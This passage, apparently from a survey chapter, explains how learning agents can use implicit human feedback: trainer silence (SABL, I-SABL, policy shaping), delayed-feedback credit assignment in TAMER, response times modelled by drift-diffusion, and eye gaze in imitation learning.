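A reward-focused trainer with $e = 0.1$, $m_+ = 0.1$ and $m_- = 0.9$ stays silent after a correct action with probability 0.18 and after an incorrect one with probability 0.82. Suppose a rat appears, and the dog, which considers all four directions equally likely to be right, runs up and gets no response. By Bayes' rule, the dog multiplies the 0.25 for "up" by 0.18, which gives 0.045, and the 0.25 for each other direction by 0.82, which gives 0.205. After the four values are rescaled to add up to 1, "up" has fallen from 0.25 to about 0.07 and each of the others has risen to 0.31. An explicit punishment would have lowered "up" to about 0.04, so this trainer's silence is nearly as strong a sign that the action was wrong.

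A punishment-focused trainer has the two silence rates reversed, so the same silence would have raised "up" to 0.60. If $m_+ = m_-$, both formulas reduce to that shared rate and silence changes nothing, even when the trainer is silent nine times out of ten. An agent can therefore learn from silence only when the two rates differ.

This also means a balanced trainer's silence can be informative. Someone who ignores 10% of correct moves and 40% of incorrect ones counts as balanced in the table because both rates are below a half. With $e = 0.1$, they are still nearly three times as likely to stay silent after an incorrect move as after a correct one.

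Loftin and colleagues write that silence can be as informative as explicit feedback. In their model, if the trainer rewards every action that looks right, only actions that look wrong go unanswered, so silence is exactly as strong evidence of an incorrect action as a punishment is. If the trainer punishes every action that looks wrong, silence is exactly as strong evidence of a correct action as a reward is. With any other trainer, silence is weaker evidence than an explicit response. An explicit response has the same weight under every strategy. For example, with $e = 0.1$, a reward is nine times as likely after a correct action as after an incorrect one, whether the trainer gives rewards freely or rarely.

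### SABL and I-SABL

Loftin, MacGlashan and colleagues, in *A Strategy-Aware Technique for Learning Behaviors from Discrete Human Feedback* (2014), built two learning algorithms on this model. SABL, short for strategy-aware Bayesian learning, needs the values of $e$, $m_+$ and $m_-$ in advance:

1. For each situation, such as a rat at the top left, the agent gives every available action the same probability of being the one the trainer wants.
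2. When the situation comes up, the agent takes the most probable action.
3. It records the trainer's last response before the next situation begins, which may be a reward, a punishment or silence. A trainer who presses the wrong key can cancel the slip by pressing the right one.
4. For each action the trainer might want, the agent multiplies its probability by the chance of that response if this were the right action. It then rescales the probabilities to add up to 1.

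In practice nobody tells the agent which strategy its trainer follows. I-SABL, or inferring SABL, works out the strategy and the desired behaviour together, using a standard method called expectation maximisation:

1. The agent starts from a random guess about the correct action in every situation.
2. It treats the guess as true and checks how well each combination of $m_+$ and $m_-$ would explain all the responses so far. If the moves it counts as correct mostly earned rewards and the rest mostly met with silence, reward-focused combinations gain weight.
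3. It uses those weights to score every action in every situation:

$$\text{score}(a) = \alpha\,(n_+ - n_-) + \beta\, n_0$$

4. The highest-scoring action in each situation becomes the new guess, and the agent repeats the last two steps until the guess stops changing.

Here $n_+$, $n_-$ and $n_0$ count the rewards, punishments and silences that followed action $a$ in that situation. The weight $\alpha$ is positive as long as trainers are right more often than wrong. The weight $\beta$ is negative when the trainer seems to stay silent after mistakes, positive when they seem to stay silent after correct actions, and close to zero when they do both equally. If the agent were certain that it had the reward-focused trainer from the example above, $\alpha$ would be about 2.2 and $\beta$ about −1.5, so three silences would slightly outweigh two rewards.

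I-SABL needs some explicit feedback to start from. Until the trainer has pressed a key, repeated silence after the same move could equally well mean approval from a punishment-focused trainer or disapproval from a reward-focused one.

### What the volunteer studies tested

The first volunteer study compared SABL with two learners that treated feedback as a number. One resembled TAMER and ignored moves that got no response. The other resembled Cobot and scored silence as zero. The dog reached a fully correct policy in 53% of sessions with SABL, 17% with the TAMER-like learner and 19% with the Cobot-like one.

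SABL didn't use silence in this study, so its advantage isn't evidence that silence is useful. Loftin and colleagues ran it with $m_+ = m_- = 0.1$, a balanced strategy, so a move without feedback left its probabilities unchanged. Its advantage must come from how it handled explicit feedback. SABL kept only the last press for each rat, while the numeric learners added up every press, including mistaken ones. The numeric learners also chose the action with the highest average reward, so they would rank an action rewarded once above an action rewarded nine times and punished once by mistake.

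Only the second volunteer study tested the value of silence, because it compared I-SABL with the same balanced version of SABL. The dog became fully correct in 50% of I-SABL sessions and 23% of SABL sessions. The two were about equally quick to get half or three quarters of the situations right, and I-SABL did better only after that. This is consistent with I-SABL's need to collect enough explicit feedback to recognise the trainer's strategy before it can learn from silence.

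The second study also tested I-SABL under favourable conditions. It drew more heavily on dog trainers, and 62 of its 83 sessions began with a reward-focused strategy, compared with 64 of 144 in the first study. I-SABL's advantage would probably shrink with trainers like the Mechanical Turk workers, who mostly gave feedback on every move, because there would be fewer silences to learn from.

Loftin and colleagues used simulated trainers to test how a wrong assumption about silence affects learning. The agent had to work out which of 192 possible policies the trainer wanted in a grid world of 15 by 15 squares. Each policy was to reach one of 48 goals while avoiding up to two kinds of obstacle. The table gives the average number of steps the agent needed. "Failed" means it did not find the policy in most runs.

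| Simulated trainer | I-SABL | SABL assuming balanced | SABL assuming reward-focused | SABL assuming punishment-focused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced | 44 | 47 | 67 | 66 |
| Reward-focused | 69 | 153 | 65 | Failed |
| Punishment-focused | 76 | 191 | Failed | 51 |

Ignoring silence more than doubled the learning time when the trainer was reward-focused or punishment-focused, but the agent still learned. Mistaking disapproval for approval, or the reverse, usually stopped it from learning. I-SABL avoided both problems, though these trainers suited it unusually well. They generated feedback from the same formulas I-SABL used to interpret it, and their silence rates were always 0.1 or 0.9.

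Real trainers were less regular. In the first volunteer study, 10 of the 64 sessions that began reward-focused ended balanced, perhaps because trainers started to single out errors once the dog was mostly right. Another trainer ignored mistakes throughout but, as the dog improved, began to reward correct moves only at random, so silence that had at first indicated a mistake came to mean very little. This is similar to the assumption behind COACH that praise fades as an action becomes routine. I-SABL assumes one strategy for the whole session, so it would average the trainer's early and late habits.

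Timing is also a problem because a new rat appears every two seconds, so a late press leaves one move unanswered and mislabels the next. The model has no term for delay, though one participant wrote that their timing was off at first. Using only the explicit responses, Loftin and colleagues estimated that volunteers gave the wrong response 8.5% of the time. They could not estimate how many silences were mistakes, because the record doesn't show whether a trainer chose to stay silent or was too slow.

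### Policy shaping

SABL's treatment of rewards and punishments closely resembles a slightly older method. Griffith, Subramanian and colleagues (2013), in *Policy Shaping*, proposed that an agent should read "right" and "wrong" as labels on the action itself, without first converting them into reward. Their method has one main setting, $C$, the probability that a label is correct. If $\Delta$ is the number of "right" labels minus the number of "wrong" labels that an action has received in a given state, the probability that the action is good is

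$$P(\text{good}) = \frac{C^{\Delta}}{C^{\Delta} + (1-C)^{\Delta}}$$

With $C = 0.7$, one "right" label gives 0.7, two give 0.84, and one "wrong" label gives 0.3. An action without labels stays at 0.5.

In policy shaping, the agent also learns from a programmed reward, and it multiplies the two sources' estimates for each action. Suppose the agent's own experience favours turning left over turning right by 0.6 to 0.4, and the trainer has twice labelled turning right as correct. The products are $0.6 \times 0.5 = 0.30$ for left and $0.4 \times 0.84 = 0.34$ for right, so the agent now slightly prefers to turn right. As more labels arrive, they carry more weight relative to the agent's own experience.

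The agent uses $\Delta$ as evidence about which action is correct. A reviewer for NeurIPS, the conference that accepted the work, objected that counting labels turns them into values. The reviewer is right that $\Delta$ is a number, but the agent doesn't try to maximize it, so it has no reason to step off a path to earn praise for coming back.

If $C = 1 - e$, policy shaping gives explicit labels the same weight as SABL does and gives silence zero weight. Griffith and colleagues tested the method on a simulated trainer who sometimes said nothing. When the trainer commented on only one action in ten in a small Pac-Man game, policy shaping did about as well as an agent with no trainer. Three methods that first converted the labels into rewards did worse than that agent.

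*A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) groups policy shaping with COACH because neither treats human feedback as an ordinary reward. Policy shaping treats each label as a lasting fact about an action, while COACH treats it as a comparison with what the agent usually does. Suppose an owner praises a household robot three times for using a damp cloth, as an improvement on the wet one it used before. Policy shaping then puts the probability that the damp cloth is the right choice at 0.93. Once the robot can do better and the owner starts to disapprove of the damp cloth, three objections only return that probability to 0.5.

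### Silent Pac-Man teachers

Griffith and colleagues had tested the method only with a simulated trainer. In *Policy Shaping With Human Teachers* (2015), Cederborg, Grover and colleagues tested it with 26 people and studied what their silence meant. Participants watched five-minute videos of Pac-Man, which paused briefly after every move so that they could press one key for "correct action" or another for "bad action". On average, they pressed neither key for 30% of the moves.

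Each person first judged videos of two game boards with no instructions about silence. Then 13 of them were told that Pac-Man would take silence to mean it had not made a mistake, and the other 13 were told it would take silence to mean it could have done better. Everyone then judged the same two videos again, mirrored to make them harder to recognise.

Cederborg and colleagues gave each set of judgements to an agent learning the game by Q-learning, with $C$ set to 0.7. All the agents eventually learned to play well, so they compared average scores over the first 1,000 games, which are higher for agents that learn faster. The "simulated teacher" in the table approved only of moves that matched one particular winning policy.

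| Source of the judgements | Board 2 | Board 3 |
|---|---|---|
| No teacher | 426 | 354 |
| Simulated teacher | 444 | 372 |
| People, no instructions about silence | 462 | 413 |
| People told that silence means "good" | 447 | 371 |
| People told that silence means "bad" | 459 | 410 |

People without instructions taught better than the simulated teacher, which penalized good moves that belonged to a different way of winning. SABL could make a similar mistake, since it assumes each situation has only one correct action.

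Telling people that silence meant "good" made their judgements less useful. These teachers could stay silent while Pac-Man was doing reasonably well, and were told to press "correct" only for moves they were sure were best. They may have left out approvals that the agent needed. The margins of error are small, at most about 7 points, but they come from 30 learning runs for each teacher. Each instruction group had only 13 people, so the difference between the groups is less certain than the margins suggest.

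The researchers then changed how the agent interpreted silence. Using the judgements people had made without instructions, they counted every unanswered move as "good" in one version and "bad" in another. Counting silence as "good" helped the agent learn. It was the better choice even with the teachers who had been told that silence meant "bad".

That result appears to show that people mean approval when they say nothing, whatever they are told. Cederborg and colleagues consider this possible, but they also found a simpler explanation. They ignored the teachers and compared labelling every move in the videos "good" with labelling every move "bad". The agent did significantly better with "good". The moves came from the experimenters' own play, which was much better than random. Pac-Man won some of the games in the videos, whereas a random player nearly always dies. Labelling the unanswered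 moves "good" therefore pushed the agent towards copying a competent player, much as a demonstration would.

Suppose 80% of the moves in a video are good and teachers are equally likely to stay silent after good and bad ones. Then 80% of the unanswered moves are also good, so counting silence as approval is usually right even though silence carries no information. If teachers are instead twice as likely to stay silent after a bad move, the odds that an unanswered move is good fall from 4:1 to 2:1. Approval is still the better guess, even though each silence is evidence of a mistake.

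The two groups of experiments can therefore both be right. Loftin and colleagues' dog started with one chance in four of choosing correctly, and silence from a reward-focused trainer lowered that chance. Pac-Man's moves were mostly sensible before anyone judged them. Designers of systems that already work well can easily confuse the two questions, for instance by treating a person's failure to intervene on a robot as approval. *Retrospective Learning from Interactions* (2024) instructs the language model that interprets feedback to count a user who simply moves on as giving positive feedback. To find out whether silence adds any information, researchers would have to compare how often unanswered actions are right with how often the agent's actions are right overall.

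### Satisfied, resigned or out of the room

More recent work suggests that silence often has little to do with the last action. In *Teaching is a Process*, Hilpert, Baraka and Broekens (2026) showed 34 people videos of a cleaning robot and a robot arm that pushed a box of medication across a table, each at early, middle and late stages of training. After each video, participants wrote how they would help the robot if they could.

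Some trainers would have withheld feedback on purpose. Some wanted to let the robot explore by itself or to test what it had learned, and others thought it had mastered the task. One participant had run out of ideas and wrote, "I have reached the end of my wisdom". Silence can therefore follow good behaviour when the trainer is satisfied, or bad behaviour when the trainer has given up. A trainer who wants the robot to explore may be silent after either.

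SABL's two silence rates can describe any one of these trainers for a while, but not a person whose reason for staying silent changes as the robot improves. The evidence is limited because participants described what they would do rather than training a robot. Someone who plans to stand back and watch may still press the button when the arm knocks the medication off the table.

A trainer may also be silent because they have left. *Model-Based Exploration in Monitored Markov Decision Processes* (Kazemipour, Parisi and colleagues, 2025) studies agents whose reward exists at every step but is sometimes hidden. If a human supervisor goes home, the task and the rewards they would give stay the same, but the agent receives an "unobserved" symbol instead of a number. *Beyond Optimism* (2024) stresses that this differs from a reward of zero, which the agent sees and can learn from.

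Kazemipour and colleagues' agent learns which situations let it see rewards and seeks out those situations. If it has tried an action often enough and still never seen the reward, it assumes the action earns the lowest possible reward. In their example, going right leads to a snake and going up leads to gold bars. Going left leads to either a snake or a treasure chest, but the agent can never see which. It eventually chooses the gold, which avoids the possible snake but may mean missing the treasure.

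This cautious agent avoids actions that meet with silence, as I-SABL does with a reward-focused trainer, but for a different reason. I-SABL treats silence as evidence about the action, and more silence makes it more confident. Kazemipour and colleagues' agent infers nothing about a reward from its being hidden. It assumes the worst, and a single visible reward is enough to replace that assumption.

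A household robot would need to interpret its owner's silence differently depending on whether the owner is watching. If the owner watches it put a mug on the wrong shelf and says nothing, the robot can use the owner's usual feedback habits to interpret the silence. If the owner is at work, the silence is only missing data. A robot that can't tell whether anyone is watching will count both kinds of silence together, so every hour the owner is out will raise its estimates of how often the owner stays silent after correct actions and after mistakes. This makes the difference between the two rates harder to detect, and the robot needs that difference to learn from silence.

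## Hesitation, delay and response time

Even a trainer who watches closely responds a little late. If the agent acts several times a second, the delay makes it unclear which action the trainer meant, so designers correct for it. But the length of a delay can also be evidence, because someone who immediately picks one of two options probably has a stronger preference than someone who hesitates.

### Which action a late press refers to

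Knox and Stone encountered the problem of delayed feedback when they moved TAMER from Tetris to Mountain Car, a game in which a car rocks back and forth between two hills to build momentum. In Tetris, the agent took less than one action per second, so trainers could judge each one. In Mountain Car, it chose an action about every 150 milliseconds, so it had taken several more by the time a trainer could press a key.

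To spread the credit for a press over recent actions, the designer of a TAMER agent chooses a probability density, $f$, for the trainer's delay. If an action began $t_k$ seconds before the press and ended $t_{k-1}$ seconds before it, its share of the credit is the probability that the delay falls between those two times:

$$c_k = \int_{t_{k-1}}^{t_k} f(x)\,dx$$

Suppose a trainer presses the reward key at 10.0 s, each action lasts 0.25 s, and any delay between 0.2 and 0.8 s is equally likely. The trainer must then have been responding to something that happened between 9.2 and 9.8 s.

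| Action | Overlap with 9.2–9.8 s | Share of the credit |
|---|---|---|
| 9.75–10.00 s | 0.05 s | 8% |
| 9.50–9.75 s | 0.25 s | 42% |
| 9.25–9.50 s | 0.25 s | 42% |
| 9.00–9.25 s | 0.05 s | 8% |

TAMER compares the press, $h$, with the weighted sum of its predictions for these actions, and corrects each prediction in proportion to its share. TAMER's update rule for a single action then becomes

$$\hat{H}(s_k,a_k) \leftarrow \hat{H}(s_k,a_k) + \alpha\, c_k \Big[h - \sum_j c_j \hat{H}(s_j,a_j)\Big]$$

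If all the predictions start at zero, a reward of +1 with a learning rate of 0.5 raises the two middle actions by 0.21 and the outer two by 0.04. *Towards Interactive Reinforcement Learning with Intrinsic Feedback* (2021) describes an alternative that labels each action with the value of the press itself multiplied by that action's share. In *Improving Interactive Reinforcement Agent Planning with Human Demonstration* (2019), the labels from several presses add up, so pressing twice for one good move roughly doubles its label.

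Either way, some of the praise goes to the wrong action. This does little harm if the neighbouring actions vary, because over many presses the action the trainer meant to praise gets the most credit. But if the same useless movement always comes just before the right one, it gets a share of the praise every time.

The result also depends on the delays the designer expects. Knox and Stone ruled out anything under 0.2 s as too fast for a person, and for Mountain Car they assumed 0.2 to 0.6 s. They cited response times measured by the psychologist William Hockley, which averaged 0.54 to 1.09 s depending on the task. If trainers were that slow, a window that closes at 0.6 s would often credit actions that came after the one they meant. Even so, over 20 attempts the trained agents did better on average than two versions of a standard algorithm that learned without a trainer. Knox and Stone did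 not test a version without credit spreading, so it is unknown how much credit spreading contributed.

Later designers have not settled on one distribution. *Deep TAMER* (2017), which extended the method to agents that learn from screen images, compared a uniform distribution from 0.28 to 4.0 s with a gamma distribution, which rises quickly and then tails off. If each action lasted 0.25 s, the uniform distribution would spread the credit for a single press over 15 actions, with no action getting more than 7%. The 2021 work on intrinsic feedback calls the best choice unclear and largely unexplored, and *Prosody as a Teaching Signal for Agent Learning* (2024) still used Knox and Stone's scheme with a gamma distribution.

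### Agents that slow down

An agent can also act more slowly to give the trainer more time to respond. If each action lasts 2 seconds, a response that takes 0.8 seconds usually arrives before the next action begins.

Moving slowly all the time would waste the trainer's time, so Peng, MacGlashan and colleagues (2016), in *A Need for Speed*, made a virtual dog slow down only when it was uncertain. The dog learned household commands, such as moving a blue chair to the purple room, with the SABL algorithm. Before each step it computed the probability, $p_a$, that each available action was the right one, and from these the entropy

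$$H = -\sum_a p_a \ln p_a$$

Entropy is zero when one action has all the probability and rises as the probabilities even out. A formula converted entropy into a pause of between 0.5 and 2.0 s. The dog paused for 0.51 s when it was sure of its next step and for 1.81 s when it was equally likely to go in either of two directions.

Sixty people recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk each trained two virtual dogs, which could differ in how they set their pace. People gave the adaptive dog, which varied its speed, more explicit feedback when it moved slowly than when it moved quickly. It received about as much explicit feedback in total as a dog that always moved fast, but learned the task in fewer actions, with no significant difference in time. It also learned in less time than a dog that always moved slowly.

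Trainers may not have understood the slowness as doubt. A slow step leaves more time to press a key, and one participant reported feeling less stressed when the dog slowed down. Peng and colleagues write that they have no evidence either way. When they told participants that the dog's speed reflected its confidence, people gave more feedback, but the dog learned no faster.

Of the participants with a preference, 73% favoured a constant speed over a changing one, because they found the dog easier to predict or control. *Effect of Interaction Design of Reinforcement Learning Agents* also recommends a short delay before an agent responds, and lists response speed among the features that most affected teachers' satisfaction.

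### Why close choices take longer

Psychologists often use the drift-diffusion model to explain how long people take to make a choice. When a person chooses between two snacks, a running total of evidence starts at zero, favoring neither. Evidence for the first snack pushes the total up, evidence for the second pushes it down, and random noise moves it both ways. The person takes the first snack as soon as the total reaches a barrier at $a$, or the second as soon as it reaches a barrier at $-a$.

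On average the total drifts at a rate $v$, which represents how much more the person values the first snack. A strong preference carries it to a barrier quickly, while a weak one leaves it wandering. The height of the barrier represents caution. If $c$ is +1 for the first snack and −1 for the second, and $t$ is the decision time, then

$$\mathbb{E}[c] = \tanh(av), \qquad \mathbb{E}[t] = \frac{a}{v}\tanh(av), \qquad \frac{\mathbb{E}[c]}{\mathbb{E}[t]} = \frac{v}{a}$$

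Take $a = 1$. A person with $v = 2$ chooses the first snack 98.2% of the time, and a person with $v = 3$ chooses it 99.8% of the time, a difference of one or two choices in 100. But the mean decision time falls by 31%, from 0.48 to 0.33. Dividing the mean choice by the mean time gives the exact value of $v$ for each person.

The ratio measures preference relative to caution. Someone with $v = 2$ and a barrier twice as high takes about twice as long over the same snacks, and their ratio is 1. Comparing response times between two people can therefore mislead even when the model fits both perfectly. Measured response times also include non-decision time, which people spend taking in the options before weighing them.

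### Learning from choices and times together

Li, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing Preference-based Linear Bandits via Human Response Time*, were the first to use this ratio in a bandit algorithm, which tries to find the best of several options by testing them. Their algorithm asks a person to choose between pairs of options within a fixed total time, so slower answers allow fewer questions. For each pair, it divides the average choice by the average decision time, then fits a linear model to predict these ratios from the options' features.

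One example is an online shop whose customers skip nearly every product. The skips look alike, but a customer who hesitates before skipping probably came closer to buying. In the model, the information in a choice depends on how much choices vary, and this variance falls by a factor of seven when $v$ goes from 2 to 3. Response times lose much less of their value over the same range. When preferences are weak, choices already vary a good deal, and response times added little information in simulations.

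Li and colleagues also fitted a drift-diffusion model to each participant in three datasets of real choices and response times, then had the learner query the fitted models. Adding response times reduced the learner's errors in all three datasets, and knowing the non-decision time made little difference. However, the simulated response times came from the same kind of model that the learner assumed.

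*Preference Learning with Response Time* (Sawarni, Sarmasarkar and Syrgkanis, 2025) extended the idea to neural-network reward models. The training data for these models rarely contain the same pair twice, so the mean decision time for each pair has to be estimated, and an error in that estimate carries over into the reward. The paper's training objective starts from a rough reward model fitted to choices alone and uses the times only to correct it. Suppose the true difference in reward is 2, the rough estimate is 1.8, and the estimated time is 10% too long. Dividing choice by time gives 1.82. The corrected method gives 1.98, because the error in the time affects only the remaining gap of 0.2.

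In a test on Pick-a-Pic, a collection of human preferences between generated images, this method predicted rewards more accurately than training on choices alone, but the choices and times were again simulated. Sawarni and colleagues warn that non-decision time, which researchers often treat as constant for images, may depend on the text in language tasks.

Response times can also help when a dataset mixes people who disagree. Suppose three people mildly prefer answer A ($v = 0.5$) and one strongly prefers B ($v = -3$). The average preference favours B, but with a barrier of $a = 1$, about 55% of their choices go to A. *Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Echenique, Fallah and colleagues, 2026) recovers the average preference by giving fast choices more weight. With the same barrier, a choice made after 0.3 units of time gets a weight of about 2.3, and one made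 after 1.0 gets about 0.16. The method estimates the barrier from the response times and works even if people are anonymous and each makes only one choice.

Echenique and colleagues tested the method on 13,793 real decisions in which 98 people chose between a smaller sum of money today and $10 later. They scored each estimate by how closely its direction matched the average of the participants' individual preferences, with 1 as a perfect match. Adding response times to the choices raised the score only slightly, from about 0.993 to 0.998, because choices alone were already nearly right. The method assumes that everyone is equally cautious. If they aren't, it gives too much weight to people who are naturally quick.

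Response times produced a larger gain in predicting the choices of new people. *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling* (Sun, Xu and Wei, 2026) tested whether GPT-2, a small language model, could predict a person's choice between foods from a few of their other choices, without retraining. The data came from 42 people, some of whom the researchers kept out of training. For these unseen people, adding response times to 16 examples raised accuracy from 63.1% to 70.5%, while adding them to four examples raised it only from 58.1% to 60.5%.

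Sun and colleagues also argue that choices alone are never enough for this kind of adaptation. Their proof covers only a simplified one-layer network, so larger models might still adapt from choices alone.

### Times on language-model answers

People can choose a snack at a glance, but they have to read two chatbot answers to compare them. At 240 words a minute, an extra 100 words adds 25 seconds, which could easily hide the difference in response time between a firm preference and a mild one.

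*ResponseRank* (Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues, 2025) tries to avoid this problem by using only the order of the response times. The method groups comparisons that should be alike, for example those by one annotator on texts of similar length. Within each group, it trains the reward model to give larger differences in reward to the comparisons that were answered faster. When the groups are formed by annotator, a slow reader's times are compared only with each other. On simulated data, the method matched ordinary training with 61% to 83% as many comparisons.

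Kaufmann and colleagues found that real response times were not a useful sign of preference strength in MultiPref, a dataset in which 227 crowdworkers compared answers from language models. When they instead ranked comparisons by how far four annotators agreed, the reward model's score on a separate benchmark rose by 3 percentage points, so the method itself was sound. They suspect the annotation process was the problem. Workers also had to say how strong their preference was, rate separate qualities and justify their choice, and the recorded time may have included all of these tasks.

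A dataset that timed only the choice might give a better result. Echenique and colleagues note that standard preference datasets for language models do not yet record response times, although recording them would cost almost nothing. For now, the evidence from real response times supports using them for quick choices about food or money, but the test on chatbot answers counts against using them there.

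### Pauses while working with a robot

When someone works alongside a robot, there is often no on-screen question from which to measure response time, so the robot has to choose when a pause starts and ends. If a household robot holds out a mug and its owner hesitates before taking it, the robot could measure from when its arm stops to when the owner's hand moves. It also needs an estimate of how long this owner usually takes. A pause of 1.6 s means little if that is the owner's usual time, but it stands out if they usually take 0.8 s.

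Even an unusual pause shows only that something delayed the owner. The owner may distrust the robot's grip, find the mug awkward to hold, be distracted by a phone, or be reading the label on a jar. Repeated handovers can narrow down the cause. If the owner pauses only when the robot moves fast, its speed is a likely cause, but a pause that occurs with one heavy jar, whoever hands it over, is probably due to the jar. Distraction is harder to rule out. Li and colleagues name it as a limitation of their method and suggest using eye tracking to discard responses from people who were not paying attention.

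There is little direct evidence on learning from such pauses. *A Scoping Review and Experimental Study on Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Coroiu, Vogt and colleagues, 2026) reviews 20 studies of people training robots and cites only one as having evaluated the timing of feedback. The paper's experiment did not measure hesitation, but it suggests that when people choose to respond carries information.

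In a virtual workshop, 44 people sorted crates while a robot carried the crates back and forth. They gave a thumbs-up or thumbs-down to rate whether the robot kept enough distance from others. Some could respond whenever they liked, and the rest were prompted after every third delivery. Those who chose their own moment responded less often, 5.2 times on average compared with 9.2, and 78% of their responses were positive, compared with 93% in the prompted group. Their responses also corresponded more closely to how safe they later said they had felt. One disadvantage of the prompts was that they always appeared just after the robot had successfully delivered a crate.

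To see what people were reacting to, Coroiu and colleagues looked for the robot's closest approach to a collision in the five seconds before each response. This window is far longer than TAMER's for Mountain Car, and it allows for people who are busy with other work. They also recorded how long each person spent answering and counted that time as effort. In a drift-diffusion model, the same response time would suggest that the person was unsure about the robot, and duration alone cannot distinguish effort from uncertainty.

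## Where people look

A long response time means little if the person was looking at a phone, so Li and colleagues suggested using eye tracking to discard such responses. Other researchers have tried to teach agents directly from gaze.

### What an eye tracker records

An eye tracker films the eyes and estimates, many times a second, where on a screen or in a room the person is looking. The eyes stop at one point, often for a few tenths of a second (a fixation), and then jump to the next (a saccade). The person takes in no new visual information during the jump. Many trackers also measure pupil size, which varies with mental effort but also with screen brightness.

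Before a recording, the person looks at a few known points so that the software can match eye positions to screen positions. This calibration is never exact, and it drifts as the person moves. In Papadopoulos, Navaneethan and colleagues' *Gaze patterns predict preference and confidence in pairwise AI image evaluation* (2026), the average error was 0.76 degrees, or about 8 mm on a screen 60 cm away. That is accurate enough to tell which of two pictures someone is looking at, but an error of that size can put a reader's gaze on the wrong line of text.

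When the owner of a household robot looks at a vase while the robot dusts, the look could reflect attention, intention or evaluation. The vase may matter to the task, the owner may be about to pick it up, or the owner may dislike how close the robot's elbow is to it. Evidence that gaze reveals one of these does not show that it reveals the others. A robot that treated every long look as approval would learn to keep its elbow near the vase, even if the owner disliked it.

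### Attention: what matters on the screen

The best-developed use of gaze is in imitation learning, where an agent learns from demonstrations. The simplest form, behavioural cloning, trains a network to predict what the demonstrator did in each situation. A recording of a video game shows which keys the player pressed, but not which of the dozen objects on the screen the player was responding to. Gaze data can help identify that object.

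*Atari-HEAD* (Zhang, Walshe and colleagues, 2019) recorded the eye movements and key presses of four amateur players over 117 hours of 20 Atari games. The game paused at every frame until the player pressed or held a key. At full speed, players react 250 to 300 milliseconds late, so the recording would pair each action with the wrong image, much as a late press makes TAMER assign feedback to the wrong action.

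For each game, the researchers trained one network to predict a heat map of where a player would look. A second network chose the action. One of its channels received the game image, and the other received the same image masked by the heat map to keep the parts a player would look at. The finished agent needs no eye tracker, because it predicts the heat map itself.

With this extra input, the agents predicted the players' actions better in every game, by 7 percentage points on average. Their scores rose by 115% on average, but the gains were very uneven.

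| Game | Score without gaze | Score with gaze | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breakout | 1.3 | 16.1 | +1,138% |
| Seaquest | 206 | 841 | +309% |
| Alien | 1,082 | 2,296 | +112% |
| Ms. Pac-Man | 1,168 | 1,476 | +26% |
| Space Invaders | 247 | 248 | +0.5% |
| Freeway | 30.1 | 30.2 | +0.3% |
| Hero | 17,135 | 17,172 | +0.2% |
| Enduro | 418 | 395 | −6% |

Breakout alone accounts for about half of the average gain, and the agent still played it badly compared with the human players, who averaged 440. The median gain over all 20 games was 52%. Freeway had little room for improvement, since the agent without gaze was already within about a point of the players' average. Space Invaders is harder to explain, because gaze improved the prediction of players' actions by more than 8 percentage points but left the score unchanged. In Breakout, an improvement of less than one percentage point came with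 a score twelve times as high. Presumably a few actions decide a game of Breakout, and predicting the rest correctly doesn't raise the score.

Some of the gain did not come from gaze. In *Efficiently Guiding Imitation Learning Agents with Human Gaze* (2020), Saran, Zhang and colleagues kept the second channel but fed it the ordinary game image. This larger network also beat plain behavioural cloning, and in Bank Heist and Freeway it had the best score of all the imitation methods they compared, including those that used gaze.

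Their own method adds no channel. It uses gaze only during training, as an extra term in the loss, which is the quantity that training tries to make small. If $g_{ij}$ is the share of the player's gaze on one cell of the image and $f_{ij}$ is the share of the network's activity there, the extra term is

$$\text{CGL} = \sum_{i,j} g_{ij} \log \frac{g_{ij}}{f_{ij}}$$

If the player looks only at the ball and half of the network's activity falls on the ball, the term is 0.69. If only a tenth of the activity falls there, the term rises to 2.30. The network can still respond to places where nobody looked, but this reduces the ball's share because the shares must add up to 1. Saran, Zhang and colleagues wanted to allow such responses because players also act on things they remember without looking at them.

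With 15 minutes of demonstrations per game, the gaze term improved behavioural cloning in 19 of 20 games. The average improvement was 95%, compared with 10% for the two-channel network. In a related test, maps of on-screen motion helped less than gaze maps, so motion alone did not account for the benefit of gaze.

The same term also works in a reward model. The existing method T-REX learns a reward from playthroughs ranked from worst to best, using the comparison formula used in RLHF. Reinforcement learning then trains an agent on that reward. Adding the gaze term raised scores in 15 of the 20 games. The average gain was 390%, but its standard error was about 200 percentage points. In Ms. Pac-Man, where gaze did not help, the players divided their attention between two places and the reward model learned to attend to only one of them.

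Gaze helps partly because it reduces causal confusion, where an agent mistakes something that accompanies an action for its cause. For example, a network that sees a car's dashboard may learn to brake whenever the brake light is already on. Saran, Zhang and colleagues added a similar misleading cue by printing the player's previous action on every image. This lowered the average score by 48% for plain behavioural cloning and by 34% for the gaze-trained agents.

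Banayeeanzade, Bahrani and colleagues (2025), in *GABRIL*, designed a gaze loss specifically to address this problem and collected new gaze recordings for Atari games and simulated driving. Their gain over behavioural cloning was 179% larger than that of competing methods in Atari and 76% larger in driving. *Selective Eye-gaze Augmentation To Enhance Imitation Learning In Atari Games* (2020) instead adds a gating network that lets the agent use predicted gaze selectively, a sensible response to scores like those for Enduro.

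### Intention: what a teacher is about to do

In Sophie's Kitchen, trainers pressed the reward button to suggest which object Sophie should use next, but the algorithm misinterpreted these hints. A glance at the object might have conveyed the same thing. Andrea Thomaz, who led that work, later studied such glances with Saran and colleagues in *Understanding Teacher Gaze Patterns for Robot Learning* (2019).

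"Understanding Teacher Gaze Patterns for Robot Learning" studied where people looked while teaching a robot, either by moving its arm by hand or by demonstrating the task on video. It identified gaze patterns that revealed the teacher's intentions and tested two simple algorithms that use gaze. In a task with several steps, gaze improved recognition of the current step by up to 6%. In a single-step task, it improved the inferred reward and the resulting policy by up to 67%.

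The second result makes sense if one demonstration fits several goals. An owner who guides the robot's hand to a spot between a plate and a bowl may want the mug next to either, and a look at the plate makes the plate more likely. However, the numbers are best cases from what Saran, Thomaz and colleagues call proof-of-concept algorithms. A teacher also looks at things for other reasons. Someone steering the arm past a vase will watch the vase closely to keep the robot from touching it.

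The teaching equipment may also affect where people look. *Where Do Humans Look When Demonstrating to Robots?* (2025) notes that earlier robot studies had each used a single demonstration device, and compares people's gaze across devices on the same pick-and-place tasks. If gaze differs between holding the robot's arm and steering it remotely, a robot that learned to interpret gaze with one method could misinterpret it with the other.

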